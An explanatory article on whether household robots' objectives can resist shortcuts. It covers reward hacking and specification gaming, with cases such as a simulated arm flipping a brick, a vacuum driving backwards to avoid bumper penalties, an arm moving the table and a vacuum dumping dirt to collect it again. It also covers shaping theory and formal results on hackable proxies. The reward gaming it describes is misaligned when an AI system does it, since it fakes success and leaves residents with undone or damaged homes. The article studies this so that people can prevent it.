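# Can a household robot's objective be made robust to shortcuts?

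## What counts as a shortcut, and how a home robot is told what to do

A household robot is a machine that does chores in someone's home, such as vacuuming, clearing dishes or folding laundry. Its objective is whatever its training or its choice of actions aims to achieve. That objective may be expressed as a formula, a set of recorded demonstrations, a computer model's assessment of camera images, or a spoken sentence. These forms approximate what the resident wants with varying accuracy, so a robot can sometimes meet its objective but leave the chore undone.

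A resident might ask a home robot to clear and wipe the kitchen table after dinner. The resident wants the dishes in the dishwasher, the leftovers in the fridge, the child's homework somewhere the child will find it, and a surface clean enough to eat from. The robot could make the table look finished in much less time by pushing the crumbs under the fruit bowl and putting the plates, homework and leftovers into one drawer. If the only picture of the result comes from a camera on the robot's head, wiping the part of the table in view would be enough to make it look clean.

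Each of these is a shortcut, meaning behaviour that satisfies the stated objective, or the check on it, without achieving what the person wanted. Most research on shortcuts concerns robots and programs that learn from a reward function, a rule that scores what they do. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, to raise this score. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. For example, the amount of dirt in a vacuum cleaner's bin can be a proxy for a clean floor. Reward hacking happens when the policy scores higher on the proxy while doing worse at what people wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title's term for much the same thing, and had by then collected around 60 examples from AI research. "Shortcut" is the wider term, since a robot that copies demonstrations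 or follows a spoken instruction may have no reward to hack.

Suppose there are eight objects on the table, and an engineer's reward function gives one point for each object that leaves it and deducts a hundredth of a point per second. If carrying each object to its proper place takes 20 seconds, the whole job takes 160 seconds and earns 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 points. If sweeping all eight into the drawer takes 40 seconds, it earns 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 points, so training that raises the reward will push the policy towards the drawer. The engineer might then reward only objects that end up in the dishwasher, but the robot might respond by putting the homework in the dishwasher too.

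### Failures that are not shortcuts, and surprises that are welcome

Much bad table-clearing involves no shortcut. A robot that drops a cup on the way to the dishwasher lacks skill, and needs more practice or a better hand. It has satisfied neither the resident nor an objective that rewards putting cups in the dishwasher. A robot that breaks a glass with its elbow while reaching for a plate has had an accident, because breaking the glass did nothing to raise its score.

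These cases differ from shortcuts in what the score rewards, and video of the event may not show the difference. Under the reward function above, a cup that falls to the floor has also left the table, so the robot earns the point sooner by dropping it than by carrying it to the dishwasher. If training then makes such falls more common, dropping cups has become a shortcut, though any single drop looks like clumsiness. Hitting the glass may likewise be more than a one-time accident. A policy that runs the robot's arm through the glassware because that route is fastest will keep doing so, and the result is a side effect, a change to the home that the task did not require and the resident did not want.

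Some methods are unexpected but work well. The robot might load everything onto a tray and make one trip, or lift the tablecloth by its corners and shake the crumbs into the bin. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They place such moves on a spectrum with undesirable tricks and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. One resident might be delighted by the tablecloth method, while another might object because the tablecloth is an heirloom. The robot would make the same movements in both homes, so nobody could tell from the movements alone which was the shortcut.

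### From an instruction to a movement

Designs differ, but a current home robot typically runs through a chain of parts, and an objective enters at every one of them.

A home robot's objective starts as a short instruction, such as "Clean the table." That instruction leaves out nearly all the details, including where the homework goes, whether the candle stays, and how clean the table should be.

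A planner breaks the instruction into steps, such as collecting the plates, loading the dishwasher, wetting a cloth and wiping. *Helix*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes software in which a slower system handles high-level goals and passes them on in a numerical code. The planner's objective is to produce steps that fit the instruction, and its training or written guidance defines what counts as fitting. "Put the objects in the drawer" could pass as a reasonable step towards a clear table. If it does, every later part of the chain can work perfectly and the homework will still end up in the drawer with the lemon.

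The next component is the vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It contains the policy. The fast part of Helix issues movement commands 200 times a second. In the later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, it takes in images from the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and measurements of the robot's posture, and it controls every joint from the legs to the individual fingers. Figure calls the slow and fast systems together a vision-language-action model, so the line between planner and action model depends partly on labelling. The objective shapes this network through training, and the network need not calculate any score while the robot is wiping the table. It acts on habits it learned under the training objective, including habits that scored well for the wrong reason. These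 can lead to a wrong-object failure, in which the robot fails the task because it performs the requested action on an object that the instruction did not name.

Motor control turns the commanded joint positions into forces and keeps the robot upright. Its objective is narrow: to follow the command without falling over. This has little to do with the household task. Figure trained the lowest layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments.

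At the end of the chain, a success detector, which is a program or model, decides whether the task is complete. It may compare a final camera image with the instruction, or only confirm that each planned step has run. In daily use, its result lets the robot stop or start the next job. During training, the same result can serve as the reward, and the objective then becomes whatever the detector accepts, even if that differs from what people intended. A detector that checks only the tabletop will accept objects put away in the drawer and crumbs left under the fruit bowl. Some developers instead use a reward model, a trained network that scores the robot's execution, usually from video and the instruction.

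### Copying people, and trial and error

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. People perform the chore, often by steering the robot remotely, while software records the camera images and arm movements. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup that sends humanoid robots to clean homes, works this way. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of that magazine's report, a human pilot performs the motions for making a bed or folding laundry, sensors transmit them to the robot to copy, and the company uses data from the cleanings to train later, more independent models. Training adjusts the policy to give a high probability to the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. It minimizes the average of −log π(*a* | *o*), where *o* is the observation, *a* is the demonstrator's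 action and π is the policy. This objective measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, not how well the chore is done, so if a hurried pilot brushes crumbs from a table onto the floor, the policy is trained to do the same.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward. The policy acts, the reward function returns a number *r* at each moment, and training makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. The aim is to raise the expected sum over a whole attempt, E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ], often with later rewards counting for slightly less. A robot trained this way can outdo its teachers and find methods that none of them showed it, as in the tray and drawer examples. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed, so a small error in the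 reward can matter more as algorithms improve. Developers can also train a policy by imitation first and then use reinforcement learning to improve it. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes Tau's robots as learning at first "to imitate human performance".

### Home robots in late 2026

Tau made its cleaning service public at the end of July 2026, charging selected applicants in San Francisco $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each robot from a central location with AI assistance. CBS News described a pilot open to 1,000 households, with robots that cost $50,000 each to make. Newsroom America reported that by early November the company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings and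 was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. Cornelia Weinzierl, a cofounder, said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported that at the start of December the operator still decided when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over.

The magazine's reporter had two visits from Tau. On the first, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote controller's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The dripping taps are poor evidence about any trained objective, because a person was steering for much of the visit. Clumsy claws or the pilot's limited view would explain them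 just as well as a shortcut that leaves a bathroom looking clean but not quite finished.

1X, another robotics company, sells a humanoid named NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, as Merritt (2026) reported in February. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* said the company was targeting the end of the year for the first deliveries to private customers. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised modest tasks from the first day: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. 1X's product page, *NEO*, offers early owners "basic autonomy" and, for complex chores the robot does not know, a 1X employee who supervises it remotely at scheduled times. In late October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still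 described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. These sessions also supply training data, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

A company in Wuhan, China, announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, but reports disagree on how far it had got by June. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, wrote on 7 June that the first 100 had entered household testing, but the scene they described was in a model apartment, where the robot, SeeLight S1, served a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes. A day later, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a China Daily story on People's Daily Online, said the trial would start in the third quarter and that the company had yet to release full details. This later account quotes company executives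 by name and is safer to follow, so the trial is best treated as planned. Tesla's household robot is further off. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that Tesla had moved customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, citing the hands, durability and AI.

The best public figures on what a humanoid can do in an unfamiliar home without an operator come from Figure, which tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco Bay in September 2026. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They had trained on these chores, but never in these homes or with these toys and towels. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a tidy living room meant all 13 to 15 toys put away, a folded towel had to end up in the basket, and a made bed had to have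 a flat quilt, with its corners and the pillows in the top third of the bed. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any human safety intervention as a failure. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version without prior training on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

These strict rules make the 56% more believable as a measure of skill, but they are still proxies. As reported, the living-room rule concerns where the toys end up, so a toy that cracked on its way into the basket would seem to pass. Any shortcuts in such a test would be among the 237 successes, because a shortcut is by definition something the check lets through.

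### What makes homes difficult

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, describes the basic problem in *π0.5* (2025): "every home is different, with different objects in different places." This variation makes a robot's objective at least as hard to get right as its skills. A rule against putting things from the table into the drawer may be right in one kitchen, but it is wrong in a kitchen where the family keeps its placemats in that drawer. The same room also changes over time. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* quotes Figure as saying that a living room, unlike more structured commercial settings, "changes constantly".

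Nobody in a home measures the true outcome either. A factory can put an inspection station at the end of a fixed line and weigh, scan or test what comes off it. For a kitchen table, the true outcome includes whether it is sticky, whether the sponge had touched raw chicken, and whether the child finds the homework at seven the next morning. A camera records little of this, and the resident may only glance at the table. If the resident doesn't notice a shortcut and the company keeps the visit as training data, the shortcut is recorded as a success.

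The people who give the instructions are not engineers. The makers of SeeLight S1 told China Daily| 

that it can understand and carry out commands in everyday spoken language, which is what most households will want. Among the people who wrote in about the trial was a couple, both aged 75, who hoped for help with cooking and cleaning, reminders to take their medication, and some conversation. An engineer who writes a reward function can read the logs, notice the drawer and rewrite the rule. A resident says "clean the table" and reasonably expects the robot to know about the homework.

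Finally, damage in a real home can't be reset. A simulated kitchen can restart with its glasses intact thousands of times an hour, and Figure's testers set the scene afresh before each trial. In an occupied home, trial and error breaks real glasses, and some of what is lost, such as a discarded letter or a pet that slips out through an open door, can't be replaced. Developers therefore have good reason to do most of the training elsewhere. But this means that the objective isn't tried in a particular family's kitchen until the robot is already working there.

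## Rewards written by hand and the ways robots have exploited them

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand usually starts with a reward for finishing the chore. This reward alone may teach the robot very little, because a robot that moves at random might never finish and so never receive it. The engineer therefore adds smaller rewards for progress and penalties for time, effort or collisions.

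The University of Washington's *The Vacuum World*, a teaching simulation, gives a robot vacuum 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up. It subtracts one point per step, and 1,000 points if the robot doesn't return to where it started. Eleven pieces of dirt are therefore worth more than returning, whether or not the programmer thought about that trade-off. If the robot could reach eleven extra pieces only by stranding itself under the sofa, it would score higher by doing so, as long as the detour took fewer than 100 extra steps.

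Rewards for partial progress are hard to do without. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, the arm never learned the task. When they added a reward of 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, it slowly learned to grasp. Adding another 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick made it learn grasping faster, but it still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when they also added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

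### Robots that collected the reward without doing the job

Many of the well-known cases appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the collection that Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020. A post introducing it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list is useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because people don't submit the hand-written rewards that worked.

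In a 2004 paper on teaching reinforcement learning with Mindstorms, Lego's programmable robot kit, Peter Vamplew described a physical robot that was rewarded for staying on a marked path. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward. The path began with a straight section and then curved. The robot learned to creep backwards in a zigzag by alternating left and right turns, which let it go over the straight section again and again without following the curve.

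Suppose the robot earned one point for each second on the path. Going back and forth on the straight section for a minute would earn 60 points. A minute that included the curve would earn 60 only if the robot steered through it perfectly, because it would earn nothing while finding the path again. Going round the track could therefore never earn more than going back and forth, and it would earn less while the robot was still learning to steer. Rewarding the robot's position along the track would have fixed this, but its few sensors could not measure position. The remedy was an extra reward for choosing the forward action. The robot would earn this reward whether or not it moved, so it could also earn it while its wheels spun against a chair leg.

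While Popov and colleagues were still adjusting their rewards for partial progress, one version of their simulated Lego arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe the mistake more specifically, as a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the brick's full height without lifting the brick off the table.

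In another version, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it. The grasping reward stopped when the arm let go, and the stacking reward had not yet begun. This can happen with the reward values that Popov and colleagues published. Holding the brick yields 0.25 per step, rising to as much as 0.5 near the stacking site, while a finished stack yields 1 per step. Over a 150-step attempt, stacking early yields much more total reward than holding the brick. But a brick released slightly out of place may yield nothing, and a policy that has never completed a stack has learned only that letting go ends the reward.

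The evidence for the best-known household case is much weaker. Its first source is a tweet by Custard Smingleigh, who reported connecting a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum, rewarding speed and penalizing collisions detected by the bumper sensors. According to the tweet, the vacuum began driving backwards because it has no bumpers on the back. *Specification Gaming Examples* reproduces the tweet without a video or write-up, so the case is only an anecdote about a physical robot.

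The explanation works, at least in theory. If the reward is 1 point per metre, minus 5 for each press of the bumper, a vacuum that drives forwards for 100 metres and hits six things earns 100 − 30 = 70 points. If it covers the same distance in reverse and hits ten things, it earns the full 100, because none of the collisions presses the bumper. The reward for speed gives some protection, since a vacuum jammed against a sofa stops earning points, but it doesn't protect a vase that falls over at the first touch.

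### Paying a vacuum for dirt

In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned about a cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever robot would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. They explained that someone might still choose this score because weighing the dirt is easier than determining how clean the floor is. In a version from University of Washington lecture slides (2022), the robot repeatedly dumps the dirt it has collected and cleans it up again. Both examples are thought experiments.

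If a robot receives a reward of 1 for each unit of dirt it collects, cleaning a room with 10 units earns it 10. If it then empties its bin onto the floor and collects the dirt again, it earns 10 more, and it can repeat this until its battery runs out. After three rounds of dumping and collecting, it has 40 points, but the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first cleaning.

A time penalty large enough to stop the robot from dumping a pile and collecting it again can also stop it from cleaning at all. Suppose the whole room takes 20 minutes to clean, while a pile that the robot has just dumped takes 5 minutes to collect. The penalty must be at least 2 points a minute to make dumping not worthwhile. The robot would then score 10 − 40 = −30 for cleaning the room without dumping anything, so it does best by staying on its charger. A penalty of at least 10 points for each full bin dumped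 would work better, and the slides mention a large penalty for dumping. But the engineer has to think of dumping beforehand, the robot has to detect it, and other shortcuts, such as tipping over a plant pot, would need separate rules.

### Making a round trip worth nothing

A more general remedy dates from 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how an engineer can add payments for progress without changing which policy is best. The method is now known as potential-based shaping. The engineer gives every state *s* of the room a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Whenever the robot moves from state *s* to a next state *s*′, it receives an additional reward:

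*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. When γ is 1, *F* is the change in potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape. The robot gains by going uphill and loses the same amount by coming back down.

For the vacuum, let the potential be minus the number of units of dirt on the floor. It is −10 at the start and 0 when the floor is clean. With γ at 1, the payments for cleaning, dumping and cleaning again are:

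| What the robot does | Φ before | Φ after | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects all 10 units | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Dumps them on the floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Collects them again | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Dumping now costs what collecting again earns. The total is 10, the same as for honest cleaning, and more rounds would not change it. This follows from adding up the payments over a whole attempt of *T* steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

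*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₜ = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The sum doesn't depend on the route. Even with discounting, the robot gains nothing by dumping and collecting again. If γ is 0.99 and dumping and collecting take one step each, the robot loses 9.9 by dumping when the floor is clean. Collecting again earns 10, but one step later, so it is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which cancels the loss.

The choice of potential still matters. An engineer could instead use the amount of dirt in the bin, which any vacuum with a scale can measure. Dumping would still gain nothing, and this would be much like the score in *The Vacuum World*, which counts the dirt inside the robot. But dirt carried in from the garden would raise the total. With a potential based on the floor, bringing in 5 units loses 5 points, and cleaning them up only earns those 5 back. However, the robot must then know how dirty the floor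 is, which Russell and Norvig called more difficult to measure.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to progress rewards that were not potential-based. For example, in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. On each lap it earned points on the way in and lost none on the way out. If the reward had been the change in a potential based on distance from the goal, each lap would have added nothing.

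Under standard conditions, a policy that is best with shaping rewards based on a potential is also best without them, even if the potential is badly chosen. If the faulty height measurement in the Lego task had affected the reward only through a potential, flipping the brick would have brought one small reward, and stacking would have remained the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, other ways of adding rewards can make a worse policy look best unless the engineer knows more about the task.

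The same guarantee limits what shaping can repair, because shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward even when that reward is a bad one. Suppose the engineer keeps the reward of 1 point per unit collected and adds *F* to it. A round of dumping and collecting then earns 10 points from the original reward and 0 from *F*, so the robot still gains by dumping. The shaping has to replace the per-unit reward, and something else has to serve as the main reward. One option is a single reward of 20 points when the floor is clean, after which the attempt ends. Cleaning without dumping then earns 20 + 10 = 30 points, and so does cleaning after three rounds of dumping, so even a small penalty for time makes cleaning without dumping the better choice.

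Wiewiora explains this limit through the learning algorithm. Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Wiewiora proved that shaping a program's rewards has the same effect on its learning as leaving the rewards alone and adding the potential to its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore works like a set of first guesses. Depending on how good they are, the guesses can speed up or slow down a robot's search for the best policy, but they don't change what it is trying to maximize.

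### Goals written as tests on the finished room

An engineer can avoid rewarding progress by checking only the final state, but this test can still leave out something important. One simulated arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table, and it reached the goal by moving the table. *Specification Gaming Examples* traces the case to a bug report about FetchPush, a practice task from OpenAI, that Chopra filed in 2018 on the code-sharing site GitHub.

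In OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the default reward for a set of such tasks is −1 until the goal is reached, within some tolerance, and 0 afterwards. An arm therefore can't build up reward for partial progress without finishing. The weakness was in how the task described the goal. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version defines the goal as three coordinates for the block's final position, on top of the table. If the target stays at a fixed point in space while the table slides, the table can carry the block to it. The arm was also learning by hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it achieved. With this technique, an arm that accidentally shoves the table can learn from it how to move a block.

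The person who set up the task presumably assumed that the table would stay put. Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of simulator bugs matter outside simulators because they too result from an incorrect assumption, often about a detail the designer never considered. Tables in real kitchens can move, and tablecloths and trays move even more easily.

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household activities that Stanford researchers introduced in 2021, applies final-state tests to whole chores. Each activity's definition lists conditions in a logical language, such as which objects must be inside or on top of others and whether a surface is still stained. The robot succeeds if the conditions hold at the end, so it is free to find its own method. A robot vacuum also gains nothing under such a test by repeatedly dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again.

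But a robot can exploit anything the conditions leave out. If the test for a clean room is that no dirt lies on the exposed floor, a robot can pass by collecting 4 units of dirt and pushing the other 6 under the rug. If the engineer adds a condition about the rug, the dirt may end up behind the sofa cushions. Even the Lego task needs more conditions than it first seems to. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller test would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, and that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

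The conditions are also harder to check in a home than in a simulator. A simulator can look up the position of every object, but a home robot has to infer positions from its sensors. A simulated gripper once fooled even a human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object.

A final-state test also brings back the problem that rewards for progress were meant to solve, because a robot may never pass the test by chance. Popov and colleagues got around this by starting the arm at various points along the path of a controller that could already stack, so that some attempts needed only the last few movements. With a reward of just 1 or 0, the arm learned to stack within a million steps in every training run, which took less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward only results, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do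 the task, and someone still has to write a sound test.

### Rewards written by language models

Writing and correcting reward functions takes a lot of time, and since 2023 researchers have given some of this work to large language models. Two systems from that year, Text2Reward and Eureka, established the approach. Text2Reward turned a written description of a task into reward code that included rewards for progress. Eureka used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write candidate rewards, trained simulated robots on them, and gave GPT-4 the results to improve the code. Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by people on a range of simulated tasks.

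Language models can leave gaps much like those that human engineers leave. In a small 2025 experiment with simulated arms, OpenAI's GPT-4o had one attempt at writing a reward for sliding a puck to a target. It produced

*r* = −*d* − 0.01‖*a*‖,

where *d* is the distance from the puck to the target and ‖*a*‖ is the size of the movement command. The formula has no payment for arriving. Suppose success means stopping within 5 centimetres. Ignoring the small movement cost, a puck that stops 4 centimetres away scores −0.04 per step and one that stops 6 centimetres away scores −0.06. The reward treats a success and a failure as nearly the same result.

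The policy trained on this formula succeeded in 14% of its attempts. The correlation between an attempt's total reward and its success was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. After GPT-4o revised the reward using an approach like Eureka's, success rose to 64% and the correlation to 0.87. The original reward was a poor measure of success, but the low success rate doesn't prove that the arm had found a shortcut, because a robot can also fail when its reward is hard to learn from.

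In a second task, picking up an object and placing it at a target, GPT-4o's first reward did include a term for success, and its correlation with success was already 0.88. But it had no term for how roughly the arm moved, which would matter if the object were a wine glass. Revising the reward raised success from 37% to 52%. The experimenters then trained a policy on the revised reward while keeping it close to another policy that had learned from success alone. This raised success to 93%, but also raised the rate of abrupt movements from 24% to 58%. When they penalized rough movement instead, abrupt movements almost disappeared, but success fell to 3% and the rate of excessively large movement commands rose from 16% to 59%.

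These results cover two tasks, and each figure comes from 100 evaluation attempts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The results do support revising a reward after watching what a robot learns from it. A person or program still needs a separate measure of success to choose the best revision. If that measure compares only the block's coordinates with the target's, a reward that teaches the arm to push the table could score highest.

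## Why an incomplete measure of a chore can be exploited

The drawer, the dumped dirt and the sliding table look like separate mistakes, each with its own repair. A more general question is when training can safely raise an imperfect reward at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave that question a precise form. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

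*J*proxy(π′) > *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π′) < *J*true(π).

A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, even if training would never make that change. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a robot that scores higher on the proxy can't be doing worse at the chore.

### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true objective gives 1 point for each room cleaned. One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom.

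| Rooms cleaned | True value | Proxy without kitchen | Proxy with attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1, while the true value falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. It gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, but no switch that raises the proxy score lowers the true value.

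That safety depends on the rooms being equally valuable. Suppose the attic is worth 3 and the bedroom and kitchen are worth 2 each, and the proxy values the attic and bedroom correctly but still ignores the kitchen. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone then raises the proxy from 2 to 3 but lowers the true value from 4 to 3.

A proxy can also fail if it counts everything but ignores differences in importance. Skalse and colleagues give three rooms true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 and a proxy value of 1 point each. This pair is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the resident comes to value the kitchen at 3, the pair becomes hackable even though the proxy hasn't changed. The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

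### All policies, or a short list of them

The robot in these examples either cleans a room or doesn't, but learned policies usually assign probabilities to actions, and this removes the protection. In the house where each room is worth 1 and the proxy omits the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on nine days out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true value. If it switches to cleaning the attic every day and never cleans the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the true value drops to 1.

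Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if raising the expected score on one never lowers it on the other. They proved that in a world with finitely many states and actions, where the robot may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions by probability), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. So no useful proxy is both simpler than the true reward and safe to optimize as far as possible.

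A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Total reward therefore varies with these frequencies like height on a tilted plane. If the planes for the proxy and the true reward tilt in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Stochastic policies can change the frequencies slightly in any direction, so some policy makes that change. Considering only policies that are already close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

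The prospects are better with a finite list of policies, because there are gaps between the policies. If we slowly change the numbers in the true reward towards a reward that would reverse the order of some pair of policies, two policies tie just before the first reversal. The reward at that point differs from the true one because it gives those two policies equal value, but it is unhackable because it reverses no pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for any finite list, given mild conditions.

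*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected one of those conditions by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on a single line. Suppose a vacuum's policies differ only in how many minutes of each hour it spends in the hall instead of the kitchen. Their frequencies lie on a single line, so as hall time increases, any reward rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat. A proxy therefore ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward, ranks them in the reverse order or rates them all equally.

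The theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists. A particular proxy can still be hackable, as the attic-only one is on a list of just eight policies. There may also be little room to simplify the reward. In a world with two states, two actions and four fixed policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could give two policies equal value, but giving three equal value always made the reward constant.

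They conclude that rewards learned from human data may serve better as aids to learning than as targets to maximize. A developer would use such a reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validate it separately before release. For a table-clearing robot, validation would include checking the drawers for items from the table, as well as checking the score.

They also call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as evidence of hackability, although training that raises the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

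### Why the part left out gets worse

A robot that is indifferent to the kitchen may make it worse rather than leave it as it was. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why, using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, the robot's objective includes only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to improve an included one, and score higher.

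Suppose a robot has 60 minutes to divide between vacuuming, which a dirt sensor measures, and wiping the worktops, which nothing measures. Let the value of each task be the square root of the minutes spent on it, so the first minutes matter most.

| Vacuuming | Wiping | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 50 min | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 30 min | 30 min | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 45 min | 15 min | 6.7 | 10.6 |
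| 60 min | 0 min | 7.7 | 7.7 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, which would reassure anyone watching. After 30 minutes they diverge, and most of the loss in true value comes in the last 15 minutes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends online content, follows the same pattern. It has four attributes, and the true value eventually falls below its starting level whichever two the designers measure.

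Their strongest result is that optimizing an incomplete objective can leave the person worse off by any amount. This requires that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough to cause the loss. An unwiped worktop is fairly harmless even at its worst, but a robot that saves seconds by moving carelessly could do more harm by damaging the glassware. The argument gives no reason to expect an omitted quality to decline if it doesn't compete for resources such as the robot's time.

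*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a related account of the turning point. The possible frequencies of actions form a solid shape with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy. This may also raise the true reward until training reaches a face. Training must then move along the face, and this new direction may lower the true reward. For the robot with only an hour, the face is the one-hour limit. The robot can vacuum more without wiping less until it has no idle minutes left, after which each extra minute of vacuuming is taken from wiping. The paper proposes stopping training early, but a developer must then choose when to stop without seeing the true reward.

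Complete neglect is an extreme case. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes that behaviour depends partly on the measured score and partly on what the person wants. If the two count equally, the best split for the robot above is 48 minutes of vacuuming and 12 of wiping, for a true value of 10.4, so the unmeasured task gets too little time but isn't abandoned. The paper builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about human workers, who shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

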